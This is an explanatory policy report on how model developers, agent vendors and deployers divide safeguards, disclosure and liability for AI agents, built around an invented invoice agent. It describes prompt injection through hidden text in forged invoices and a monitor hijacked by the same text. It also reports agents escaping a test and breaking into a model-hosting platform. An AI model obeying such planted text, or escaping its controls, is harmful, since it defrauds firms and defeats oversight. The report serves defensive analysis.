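Deployers can easily buy human oversight, since many agent products can pause and ask for approval, but it is harder to tell whether that oversight works. Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both warn of approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests start accepting them without reading. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit this by wearing reviewers down or giving them harmless-looking summaries. Anthropic's data on how people use its agents suggest that experienced users supervise differently rather than simply stop supervising. They let more actions through automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. Given the risk of approval fatigue, a deployer that asks for approval only of large payments is likely to get more attention for each request than one that asks about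 everything.

### The value of each safeguard for the invoice agent

In the invoice example, the developer could train the model to ignore instructions in the documents it reads. The deployer could have an employee approve large payments. Suppose that without either safeguard the firm has a 2 percent chance each year of losing 200,000 dollars to a forged invoice. Its expected loss, the chance multiplied by the amount, is 4,000 dollars a year.

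Suppose also that hardening costs 50 dollars a year per deployer and halves the chance of loss, while human approval costs 1,000 dollars and cuts the chance to a quarter. All these numbers are invented. The yearly gain from a safeguard is

net gain = 4,000 × (1 − r) − c

where r is the fraction of the original risk that remains and c is the cost. If the effects of the two safeguards multiply, using both leaves one half of one quarter of the risk, or one eighth.

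| Safeguards | Yearly chance of loss | Expected loss (dollars) | Cost (dollars) | Net gain (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 4,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Hardened model | 1% | 2,000 | 50 | 1,950 |
| Human approval | 0.5% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Both | 0.25% | 500 | 1,050 | 2,450 |

The best division uses both companies. If one company had to do the whole job, the deployer would be the better choice, because approval alone gains 50 dollars more than hardening alone. But this would lose the 450 dollars a year that hardening adds when approval is already in place. Calling either company the "cheapest" avoider is misleading here, since hardening costs far less for each dollar it saves but approval prevents more of the loss.

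A developer can harden a model once for all its deployers, so the cost per deployer is low. If hardening cost 500,000 dollars and the model had 10,000 deployers, each one's share would be 50 dollars. No single deployer would spend 500,000 dollars to save 2,000 dollars. This is a reason to give developers the work that benefits all their customers, particularly since nearly every agent in the AI Agent Index runs on a model from one of three companies.

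The answer changes if hardening works better than assumed, because adding approval to hardening is worth its 1,000 dollars only if hardening leaves more than a third of the original risk. If the developer could remove three quarters of the risk through hardening, the firm would do better to drop the approval step for these payments. The best division of work can therefore change with every new model, and a contract or standard that fixes it for several years may require safeguards that have come to cost more than they save.

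The effects may also fail to multiply because the two safeguards may stop the same attacks. In the extreme case, a person would catch every forged invoice that hardening would have stopped. Both safeguards together would then leave a quarter of the risk, the same as approval alone, and the money spent on hardening would be wasted. Some overlap is likely with any pair of defences. Shavit and colleagues describe a case in which the same malicious text hijacks both the agent and a second AI system that monitors it. A person checking payments is less exposed to that problem, but an employee who knows that the model is hardened may check less carefully. This is one of several ways in which one company's precautions can change another's.

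These figures leave out the supplier's losses. Approval of large payments would not have stopped the agent from emailing the supplier's bank details to the impostor. Suppose the leak is as likely as the false payment and would cost the supplier 50,000 dollars, an expected loss of 1,000 dollars a year. Hardening halves that loss and approval doesn't change it, so hardening alone now gains 2,450 dollars, compared with 2,000 for approval alone. Which company seems best placed to prevent the harm therefore depends on whose losses are counted, and a deployer that looks only at its own accounts would leave out the supplier's.

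### How developers of agent products handle the risks

Developers of agents often know of risks that they do not consider theirs to fix. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM, all of whom had worked on the risks of agents that the company was building for users. Before the interview, each developer rated how relevant various risks were to their product. They then ranked five relevant risks and drew a diagram of one that their team had tried to reduce, with its causes on one side, its consequences on the other and the team's safeguards in between.

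Fifteen of the 35 described limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or fell outside what they saw as their own role. One developer's agent depended on a tool with a security weakness, but fixing it was "not a priority" for the team that had built the tool, so the developer's own team had to look for workarounds. Under the best-placed-party rule, the team that built the tool should have fixed it. Both teams belonged to one company, which had an AI ethics board and software for managing AI risks. Separate companies have no common manager to settle such disputes, though a contract between them might at least specify who is responsible for a fix.

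The developers tended to rank risks by their effect on the product. Fourteen prioritized risks that would make the agent worse at its task, 12 prioritized failures after release, and 11 prioritized breaches of regulation. They paid less attention to wider harms such as job losses or violations of users' privacy. Twenty-two mentioned the engineering work that safeguards require, and ten said this work competed with business priorities. A vendor that ranked risks this way would probably worry more about the manufacturing firm's $200,000, since the firm is its customer, than about the supplier's bank details.

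Developers also did not always have a good safeguard available. One called the disclaimer their team used "a crappy solution". Thirteen said that agents were too new for mature controls to exist, and ten struggled to assess the risks. Seventeen worried that the controls were inconsistent, often because they also ran on language models.

Many of the safeguards limited what the agent could do on its own. Fifteen developers restricted how freely it could adapt, for example by fixing its possible actions or the format of its answers, and seven made it wait for a person's confirmation. One team replaced its adaptable agent with a predefined workflow. Twelve developers described a trade-off between reducing risk and keeping the agent useful. The invoice calculation omits this loss of usefulness. With a hardened model, adding human approval gains the firm 500 dollars a year, but approval would no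 longer be worthwhile if slower payments cost the firm more than that in missed discounts.

The counts show how many developers raised each point in conversation, not how common each problem is in the industry. The study covered only one company, IBM, and Lee and colleagues chose people who already worked on risks. These people were probably more aware of risks than most developers are, which makes the gaps in ownership more worrying.

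### Where the rule strains

The best-placed-party rule is hardest to apply when control over a safeguard changes hands, when nobody knows in advance which companies will be involved, or when the information needed for a decision is spread among several companies.

A developer that hosts its own model can correct it for every customer or withdraw it. It loses that control when it publishes the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, because anyone can then download the model, alter it and run it. Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer that publishes its weights, or loses them in a leak, can in effect no longer shut down the systems that others build with them. The developer therefore has to do its part earlier. It can test what the model would do if someone deliberately retrained it for harm, and filter dangerous material out of the training data, which is currently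 the safeguard that is hardest to remove afterwards. It can also release the model in stages and stop if problems appear.

After releasing an open-weight model, its developer could still publish a hardened version, but each vendor or deployer would have to install it. A firm that downloads both a free model and a free agent may have no vendor, in which case it has to build, test and monitor the agent itself. The rule would not normally give these tasks to a manufacturer with no AI specialists, but nobody else can do them for that installation.

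An agent that chooses other companies' agents while it is running creates a different problem. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings. In the first, one organisation governs all the agents and can change any of them. In the second, several organisations put agents on a shared platform and accept its rules, but each controls only its own agents. In the third, the open internet, there may be no common rules. As an agent works further outside its own organisation, other parties control more of the available safeguards.

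Suppose the invoice agent needs to check a foreign tax number, finds another company's agent in an online directory and sends it the invoice. Nobody at the manufacturing firm has assessed that agent, and its vendor may not know that the firm exists. The firm can still apply least privilege again by limiting its agent to a list of approved partners, though this makes the agent less flexible. It is much harder to prevent failures that arise only when two agents interact, even though each worked properly in its own tests. The two vendors could test their agents together, but they may not want to reveal how their products work, and they cannot test every possible pair.

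This is mostly a problem for the future. In mid-2026 Reid and colleagues found few companies deliberately building systems of connected agents. Where a system had several agents, one usually handed the whole task to the next, and all of them belonged to the same organisation. But consumers' own agents have begun to use companies' online services, and those companies have no say in how the agents were built or what their owners allow them to do.

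Companies may also disagree about who should control a safeguard. If the invoice agent logs into a supplier's ordering website through the firm's account, the website might want to block it as a security risk, while the firm might insist on its right to use an agent. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models this as a bargain among the account holder, the agent's vendor and the website. If the website can refuse any agent, the other two invest too little in making agents work well there, because it could shut them out later. If the account holder can always send an agent, the vendor invests too little in safety, because others bear some of the harm. Zhang and Xu favour certification, under which the website must admit agents that meet a safety standard and may refuse the rest. Their simulations illustrate the theory and are not estimates from real disputes. Certification requires someone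 who can reliably tell safe agents from unsafe ones.

Even with one vendor, a hosted model and no other agents, the companies may struggle to work out who should do what. The 2 percent chance of loss in the invoice calculation depends on how many forged invoices the deployer receives and how often hidden text fools the developer's model. Neither company can estimate that chance alone, so neither can tell whether hardening or approval is worth its cost. Calabresi and Hirschoff's question, who is best placed to compare the costs and act, may have no good answer until the companies share what they know.

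Barrett and colleagues expect vendors and deployers to request the information they need, but a customer that cannot inspect a model has trouble checking the answers it receives. The customer can test the agent from outside, for instance by sending it invoices with hidden instructions. If the agent resisted all of 100 independent tests, the customer could be 95 percent confident only that such attacks succeed less than about 3 percent of the time. The result would also apply only to the kinds of attack the customer had thought of and the version of the model it had tested.

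Some vendors send engineers to work inside the customer's organisation and adapt the agent to it, as Reid and colleagues describe. People who know the agent then work alongside people who know the business. A small manufacturer that buys a standard product will rarely get that service, and has to decide which payments to check based on what the vendor and the developer choose to tell it.

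## Who must tell whom what

Usually no law requires the vendor to tell the manufacturing firm how often hidden text fools its invoice agent. Existing disclosure duties fall mainly on developers of the largest models and on vendors of agents for a few sensitive uses, such as hiring. Many require reports to the authorities rather than warnings to customers or victims.

### Down, up and outward

Deployers need to know an agent's limits before they rely on it, so developers and vendors have to pass this information down the value chain. The developer might tell the vendor that its model follows hidden instructions in 3 of every 100 documents that contain them. The vendor could then strip invisible text from invoices before the model reads them, or choose another model. The manufacturing firm could not repair the model, but if the vendor passed the figure on, the firm could require an employee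 to approve any payment to a new account.

The figure, like the results of a customer's own tests, applies only to certain attacks and one version of the model. A score of 99 percent for reading genuine invoices correctly would not measure how well the model handles forged ones. The vendor needs a document at purchase and a notice whenever the developer updates the model.

Deployers have to report incidents to vendors, and vendors to developers, because no single deployer sees enough of them. In the invented numbers used earlier, each firm without safeguards had a 2 percent chance a year of losing money to a forged invoice, so on average it would wait 50 years for its first case. If the cases are independent, a vendor with 100 such customers has an 87 percent chance of at least one case each year (1 − 0.98^100). A developer with 10,000 such deployers would expect 200 cases a year. Even if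 only one victim in ten reported the loss, the developer would have 20 examples to train the model against. But it would not know how common the attack was, because it could not tell how many firms had failed to report it.

Deployers also need to tell vendors and developers about unexpected uses. If the manufacturing firm starts using its invoice agent to sort job applications, the vendor's tests on invoices don't cover the new use, and the vendor may not know about it.

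Outside the chain, a regulator can compare reports from several companies and order a repair. A competitor can test its own model for the same weakness, and another deployer can block the impostor's bank account. The supplier can warn its other customers about the impostor, but only if someone tells it that its bank details have leaked. It needs to know this within hours and has little use for the model's test results. OpenAI warned Hugging Face almost eight weeks after its staff first saw the behaviour. The public can rarely act on a single incident, but researchers can use published reports to check companies' claims, and legislators can use them to judge whether the rules work.

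### The EU AI Act

The AI Act divides duties to inform among model developers, vendors and deployers. Its heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, which are either part of regulated products such as medical devices or meant for listed uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring. It adds rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones.

| Who must inform | Whom | About what | Applies from |
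|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model | Vendors that build on it | The model's capabilities and limits | 2 August 2025 |
| Developer of a systemic-risk model | The EU's AI Office | Risk assessments and serious incidents | 2 August 2025 |
| Vendor of a high-risk agent | Deployers | Instructions for use, including accuracy and known risks | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Vendor of a high-risk agent | Authorities | Serious incidents | In practice, the same dates |
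| Deployer of a high-risk agent | Vendor and authorities | Risks and serious incidents it notices | The same dates |
| Original vendor | A company that turns its agent into a high-risk one | Documentation, failure modes and access for tests | The same dates |

The later dates come from the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026. The listed uses come under the high-risk rules in December 2027 and the regulated products in August 2028. Older guides give an earlier date for incident reports. For example, the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives August 2026. The Omnibus did not change the reporting article, but that article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not yet apply.

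An agent that pays bills is on neither high-risk list, so its vendor will not have to give the manufacturing firm these instructions even after 2027. The model developer, however, must give the vendor documentation good enough for the vendor to understand what the model can and cannot do, although the developer may protect its trade secrets. Developers of free, open-source models do not have to provide this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk.

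Older agents may also be exempt from the high-risk rules, which will cover a system sold before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. Vendors update their agents constantly, so whether the rules apply to an older agent will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

Developers of systemic-risk models can meet their duties by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that spells out what the Act demands of them. If they do, authorities presume that they comply. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, the Code requires developers to test a model as part of an agent with tools, as well as on single questions. They must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. By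 the time of release, they must give the AI Office a report on the results and the safeguards, though they may deliver it up to 15 business days late if they act in good faith. A vendor choosing a model for its invoice agent has no right to the full report.

The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, through five days for a serious cyber-security breach, to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025).

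### Turning an ordinary agent into a high-risk one

If the manufacturing firm adapted its invoice agent to screen job applicants, the agent would become high-risk. The firm would then become its legal provider and take on a vendor's duties, and the original vendor would no longer count as the provider of that version. Article 25(2), as the Omnibus rewrote it, requires the original vendor to give the firm enough technical documentation to check that the agent complies, describe known limitations and failure modes, and provide targeted access for testing. A vendor that breaches these duties can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

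The vendor owes none of this if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to become high-risk. That exception is easy to use, so cautious vendors will probably put such a restriction in their standard terms. A firm that made the system high-risk anyway would take on a vendor's duties without any right to the information it needed to fulfil them. This might discourage firms from converting systems recklessly, but it would not help applicants if a firm ignored the restriction.

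The amended article does not define how clear the vendor has to be. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft Commission guidelines on a related question, whether a general-purpose agent counts as high-risk. Under that draft, the vendor has to exclude high-risk uses consistently in its instructions, contracts and terms of service, and a disclaimer does not help if its other materials suggest that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. If authorities read Article 25(2) the same way, a vendor could not advertise its agent to recruiters and then refuse to document it.

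The vendor may also lack the most useful facts, because the developer ran the tests on the model. Article 25(4) partly addresses this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each supplier of a model, tool or component, setting out the information and technical access the provider needs. The rule covers toolmakers that otherwise fall outside the Act's main categories, except those that publish their tools under a free and open-source licence. The same maximum fines apply. In the hiring example, the manufacturing firm would have to negotiate these agreements itself, and it has far less bargaining power than a model developer.

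Once the high-risk rules apply, a company that makes both the model and the agent will generally report incidents to the AI Office, while a vendor that builds on someone else's model will report to a national authority. If ten vendors' agents fail because of the same model, the reports might therefore go to several national authorities, none of which would see the pattern. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body should pool the information already collected under the Act. But the AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, and only some of them deal with safety or enforcement.

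Companies must report an incident once they can link it to their system or model, and Gardhouse and colleagues expect that link to be difficult to establish for agents. The model, a tool and the deployer's settings may all contribute to the harm, and different companies hold the evidence about each, so every company could honestly conclude that it had not established a link to its own product.

### American reporting laws

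California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and places extra duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). These large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and, before releasing a model, a summary of its capabilities, its limitations and their safety assessments. Vendors can read these documents, but neither vendors nor deployers have to report anything.

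A developer has 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. According to the law's text on Counsel Stack, the report needs to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. The public can also file reports. Large developers must also send the office confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to a million dollars per violation, but only the attorney general can sue to collect it.

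Few incidents qualify. The law covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a single event on the scale of 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. It also covers loss of control, or theft of a model's weights, if someone dies or is injured. National Law Review also lists a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls. The forged invoice fits none of these categories. The Hugging Face breach killed or injured no one, so it would probably qualify only if the agents' conduct counted as that kind of deception.

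After the breach, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked officials how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On 16 November they recommended widening the definition of a reportable incident and cutting the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. The recommendations have no legal force, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026) notes. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "full incident reporting" into law, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

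The wider definition would matter more than the shorter deadline. OpenAI informed Hugging Face and the public within about two days of connecting its agents to the attack, so a 48-hour limit from that point would have changed little. But its agents had already reached the internet in late May. If that had counted as a reportable loss of control, then even with a 15-day deadline the state would have received a report in June, a month before the break-in. This assumes the team that saw the behaviour would have recognised it as reportable, and that the state would have known what to do with the report. SB 53 lets the state pass reports to other agencies but does not require anyone to warn a likely victim.

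New York and Illinois have also enacted laws requiring developers of the most powerful models to report incidents, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). There is no general federal equivalent. SB 53 allows California to accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws. The law lets developers design their own safety practices and gives the state some means of checking their claims. The writers accept that it is only a first step and that the state needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One of them has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. From 2027, the office must publish a yearly anonymised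 summary of the incidents it has reviewed. Because the reporting threshold is so high, the first summary may cover very few incidents.

### Pooling what companies learn

Reports to an authority help other companies only if someone analyses them and passes on the lessons. Trout and colleagues recommend several ways to do this. Insurers would build a shared database that combines public incidents with those their customers report, using the same categories for both. NIST would run a voluntary, anonymised scheme modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. An information-sharing and analysis centre for AI would resemble the bodies through which banks and other industries exchange warnings about cyber-attacks. Disclosure of severe incidents would be compulsory, as it is for serious cyber incidents at companies listed on American stock exchanges.

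If the manufacturing firm reported the forged invoice to the sharing centre, other firms could block the impostor's account the same day. The database would take months or years to become useful, but it could eventually show which safeguards are associated with fewer losses. Compulsory disclosure would inform investors and the public, including about incidents that a company would prefer to hide.

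The aviation scheme is best suited to near misses, such as a false payment that an employee stopped in time. Pilots and other aviation workers send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator does not use the reports for enforcement unless they concern crimes or accidents. A pilot who broke a rule by mistake and reported it within ten days can usually also avoid a fine or suspension. NIST would be well suited to run an AI version because it also sets no penalties.

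Anonymity would protect deployers better than model developers. Thousands of firms might report that an agent almost paid a forged invoice, and nobody could tell which firm had filed which report. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so anyone who follows the news could identify the developer whose agents escaped from a test and broke into a model-hosting platform. The scheme would therefore probably reveal more about everyday failures at deployers than about rare, serious ones at developers.

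Trout and colleagues are encouraged by the Closed Claims Project, in which American anaesthetists studied pooled malpractice claims. They credit the resulting practices with contributing to a sharp fall in deaths. The project is a good precedent for learning from failures that are rare at any single hospital. But the anaesthetists studied injuries to similar patients during similar procedures. Agents do many different jobs, and their models change every few months, so a lesson about one version may not apply to the next.

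Pooling also requires companies to describe incidents in the same way. The Commission's draft guidance is meant to align European reports with the incident monitor and common reporting framework of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which state-appointed experts wrote before SB 53, similarly suggested a public registry of AI incidents, like the registries for aviation and medicines, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*.

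### Records that must survive a handoff

A report is only as good as the records behind it, and these are easily lost when one company's agent passes work to another's. Suppose the outside agent that checks tax numbers in the earlier example reads the hidden text in the forged invoice. It replies that the number is valid and that the supplier has moved to a new bank account, and the invoice agent then pays the impostor.

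The manufacturing firm's logs record the new account number as coming from a trusted partner. If the tax agent's vendor deletes each invoice after checking it, or keeps only the visible text, nobody can find any hidden instruction. Nobody can then tell whether the tax agent obeyed an attacker or invented the new account, or whether the invoice agent misread a harmless reply. Each explanation calls for a different repair by a different company.

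| Record | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Identity and version of each agent, its model and its instructions | Which product failed, and whether someone can reproduce the failure |
| The authority passed on with the task | Whether the tax agent was meant only to check a number or could also change payment details |
| The original invoice, including invisible text | Whether the attack arrived with the file |
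| The tax agent's full reply | Whether the new account number came from that agent |
| The source of each fact the invoice agent used | Whether it relied on the firm's own records, the invoice or the reply |
| Actions, approvals and their times | Who could have stopped the payment, and when |
| A case number shared by both companies | Which entries in their separate logs belong together |

The record of where each fact came from is probably the easiest to lose. Agents often summarise what they read before passing it on, and a summary can present what an attacker wrote as fact. If the tax agent had labelled the account number "found in the invoice, not confirmed", the invoice agent could have applied a stricter rule to it, and the record would have helped prevent the loss as well as explain it.

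Companies can avoid sharing all their records in advance if each stores a cryptographic hash of the invoice, a short code calculated from the file. Changing a single character in the file produces a different code, so matching codes are strong evidence that both agents handled the same file, and neither company has to show the other its contents. At least one company must keep the original, because a hash cannot restore a lost invoice.

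The parties also have to agree how long to keep the agent's logs. The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk agents to keep logs under their control for at least six months, but this rule does not cover an agent that pays bills. Fraud may come to light only when the real supplier complains that it has not been paid. If invoices fall due after 60 days and the vendor deletes logs after 30, the logs will be gone by then. Keeping logs longer carries a risk, because they contain bank details that a thief could use.

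### Information without control

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that better disclosure would be enough, because of what they call the "many-hands problem", a term from older work on responsibility for computer systems. The AI Act assumes that a vendor or deployer can manage an agent's risks once companies further up the chain have described them. But the description may come too late or be too general, and the recipient, which still has a legal duty to manage the risks, may have no technical means of monitoring or overriding the agent. When several companies' agents interact, the information needed to understand the risk may not exist in any one company.

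The usefulness of a warning depends on what the recipient can do about it. The manufacturing firm can add an approval step if it is warned about hidden text, but it can do much less if it is warned that its vendor's software sometimes fails to carry out an order to stop. Switching vendors might not help, because so many agents run on the same few developers' models. Disclosure therefore works best for risks that a deployer can contain by limiting permissions. For other risks, the company that can fix the problem should be required to do so.

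Access can give firms some of the control they lack. The test access in Article 25(2) would let a firm find failures that the vendor had not thought to describe. Gardhouse and colleagues also want companies further down the chain to have the technical means to monitor agents and step in. Neither measure would help a small firm that has nobody to run the tests. Such a firm might be better served by a vendor that ships the agent with safe limits already in place.

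### Secrets, lawsuits and competitors

Companies have good reasons to withhold some information. A detailed account of which hidden instructions fool a model would help vendors block those instructions, but it would also help criminals write better ones. Test results may also reveal how a developer trains its models. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests. The reports go to legislators and the governor instead, and even then may omit what companies call trade secrets, as CalMatters (2025) reported.

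Different recipients can get different levels of detail. The deployer needs to know what kind of failure to expect and how to limit it, whereas the regulator may need to see the attack itself. The supplier could learn that its bank details had leaked without learning anything about the model. Software companies already delay publishing a weakness until the software's maker has had time to fix it. Secrecy is harder to justify when only the company decides what is secret. Under California's recommendations, licensed outside testers would give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News.

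Fear of lawsuits is also reasonable. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. The complaint counts more than 80 losses of control, a figure taken from OpenAI's own report to the attorney general, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint also cites research OpenAI had published. Other companies may decide it is safer to investigate less and write less down. But the complaint also criticizes OpenAI for a lack of transparency, so withholding information carries legal risk too.

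According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has stated that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This offers weak protection, since a claimant could still use the facts in the report. A safe harbour, such as the aviation scheme, would go further by shielding a company from some legal consequences if it meets certain conditions. A stronger version for AI might bar regulators from fining a company over a mistake it reported promptly and repaired.

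A safe harbour can also hurt the victims. If a court could not see anything connected with a report, the supplier might be unable to prove how its bank details leaked, and a company could keep damaging evidence out of court by reporting it. Under American law on air accidents, claimants cannot use the official investigators' conclusions about the cause in a suit for damages, but they can obtain the underlying facts. An AI scheme could likewise protect the company's report and analysis while leaving its original logs open to the court. Protection should lapse if the company lied or reported late, because the scheme is meant to encourage prompt, honest reports.

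Cooperation among competitors raises antitrust questions, because rivals can use information about each other's prices, output or plans to avoid competing. Two developers can tell each other about an attack on their models with little antitrust risk. But customers may suffer if the developers also discuss when they will release their next models, or agree not to add an expensive safeguard. A neutral body reduces the risk by collecting reports from each company and sending back only a description of the weakness and its remedy.

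In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already exempts companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyber threats for defensive purposes. The hidden text in the forged invoice would probably count as such a threat, but an agent paying the wrong supplier by mistake, with no attacker involved, probably would not. A centre that collected reports of both kinds of failure would therefore need wider protection or very careful rules about what its members discuss.

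## How a duty placed on one company changes what the others do

Companies that share everything they know about an agent's risks may still do too little about them, because each bears only part of the loss. A legal duty can correct this for the company it covers. But the other companies may then do less, because they know that company has to act.

### Shared losses and weak incentives

*Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) uses an example to show how much care a party will take. An accident would cause a loss of 100. Without any care, its probability is 15 percent, so the expected loss is 15. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the probability to 10 percent, for a total cost of 13. High care costs 6 and lowers it to 8 percent, for a total of 14. Moderate care is best for society, and a party will choose it if it has to pay for all the harm but will take no care if it pays for none.

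Now suppose the party pays only half of any loss because another company pays the rest. Taking no care costs it 7.5 on average, while moderate care costs it 8, which is 3 for the precaution plus 5 for its share of the expected losses. Spending 3 would prevent expected losses of 5, but the party will take no care because it would pay the full 3 and save only 2.5.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's analysis to the companies behind AI agents and concludes that a party that is not exposed to losses will invest too little in preventing them. For example, the person who approves an agent's last step may be held responsible for a mistake, while the designer of the memory system that caused it is not.

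Sharing a loss can lead to too much care as well as too little. In *Shared Liability and Excessive Care*, Guttel, Procaccia and Winter imagine two factories that pollute a lake. Each could install a filter for 6, and contamination would cost 10. If one filter is enough to protect the lake, one factory should install it, but neither does because each expects to pay only 5 for the contamination. If protecting the lake takes both filters, they are not worth buying, because together they cost 12. Yet once one factory has a filter, the other would have to pay the whole 10 if it didn't have one, so it buys one too.

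Economists have a remedy for weak incentives in teams, but it is awkward to apply. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) showed that an outsider can stop team members from free-riding with a scheme that does not "balance the budget", meaning that the members' rewards or penalties do not add up to the team's gain or loss. For example, the developer and the vendor of the invoice agent might each have to pay the full 200,000 dollars after a false payment. Each would then weigh its precautions against the whole loss, but together they would pay 400,000 dollars, and someone would have to decide who keeps the extra 200,000. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) adds that such a scheme does not generally produce the best level of effort if the members dislike risk. A small vendor facing a ruinous bill surely would.

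Giving one company a duty to act also changes the value of the other companies' work. According to *Incentive Design with Spillovers* (2024), when one member of a team works harder, colleagues whose work complements that effort have more reason to work hard too, while those whose work can replace it have more reason to free-ride.

Both effects can occur with agents. If deployers had to review their agents' logs, they would value good logs more, and vendors would have more reason to provide them. But approving payments and hardening the model partly substitute for each other. In the earlier figures, hardening saves the manufacturing firm 2,000 dollars a year without approval but only 500 with it. A rule requiring approval would make the firm less willing to pay for a hardened model, so the developer would have less reason to build one.

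### A model of two companies

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) treats this problem as a game between a developer, which makes a general-purpose model, and a specialist, which adapts it for a particular market. The specialist most resembles an agent vendor.

In the simplest version, safety is a single number. The developer moves first and brings it to b0. The specialist sees this and raises it to b1, or leaves it where it is. The product then earns revenue of r × b1, of which the developer keeps a share d. Each company pays for its own safety work, and its costs rise with the square of the improvement it makes:

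developer's profit = d × r × b1 − c0 × b0^2

specialist's profit = (1 − d) × r × b1 − c1 × (b1 − b0)^2

Here c0 and c1 set how expensive safety is for each company. Either company can withdraw if it would lose money, and both then earn nothing.

To solve the game, start with the specialist's choice, since it moves last. A small increase in b1 earns the specialist (1 − d) × r per unit and costs it 2 × c1 × (b1 − b0) per unit. It keeps improving the product until the two are equal, which gives

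b1 = b0 + (1 − d) × r / (2 × c1)

The specialist adds the same amount whatever the developer has done. The developer can foresee this, so it knows that each unit of its own work will raise final safety by one unit and earn it d × r. It stops when that equals its own extra cost, 2 × c0 × b0:

b0 = d × r / (2 × c0)

Suppose r, c0 and c1 all equal 1 and the companies split revenue equally, so d is 0.5. The developer brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. Each receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875. This example uses the one-attribute game with a fixed split and omits the bargaining over revenue that Laufer and colleagues also study.

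Both companies would earn more if both did more safety work. Their combined profit would be highest if each added 0.5, bringing final safety to 1 and giving each a profit of 0.25. They stop halfway because each pays for all of its own work but gets only half the revenue from it, as in Holmstrom's model of teams.

### Minimum standards for one company or both

In the example, a regulator can set a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the developer's model, the specialist's finished product, or both. The table shows how the companies respond.

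| Floor | Developer's safety level | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.45 for the specialist | 0 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.0225 |
| 0.6 for the specialist | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.3 for the developer | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.185 | 0.2125 |
| 0.3 for the developer, 0.6 for the specialist | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

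A floor of 0.45 for the specialist lowers the product's safety level from 0.5 to 0.45, which Laufer and colleagues call backfiring. This happens because the floor lets the developer stop working on safety. Without a floor, if the developer did no safety work, the specialist would sell a product with a safety level of only 0.25. With the floor, the specialist has to do all the work up to 0.45 itself. This costs it 0.2025 and earns it 0.225, so it stays in the market with almost no profit. The developer also gets 0.225, at no cost, which is more than it earned before.

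In this example, a floor below 0.375 for the specialist changes nothing, because the developer would earn less by relying on the floor than by doing its usual work. A floor between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety to the floor. A floor above 0.5 increases safety, unless it is so high that the companies give up on the product. So a rule can backfire only if it requires less than the companies would have done anyway.

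A minimum of 0.6 for the specialist alone makes the product safer, but the developer contributes just enough to keep the specialist in the market. Adding a minimum of 0.3 for the developer makes the product equally safe, divides the work equally and leaves both companies better off than they would be with no rules.

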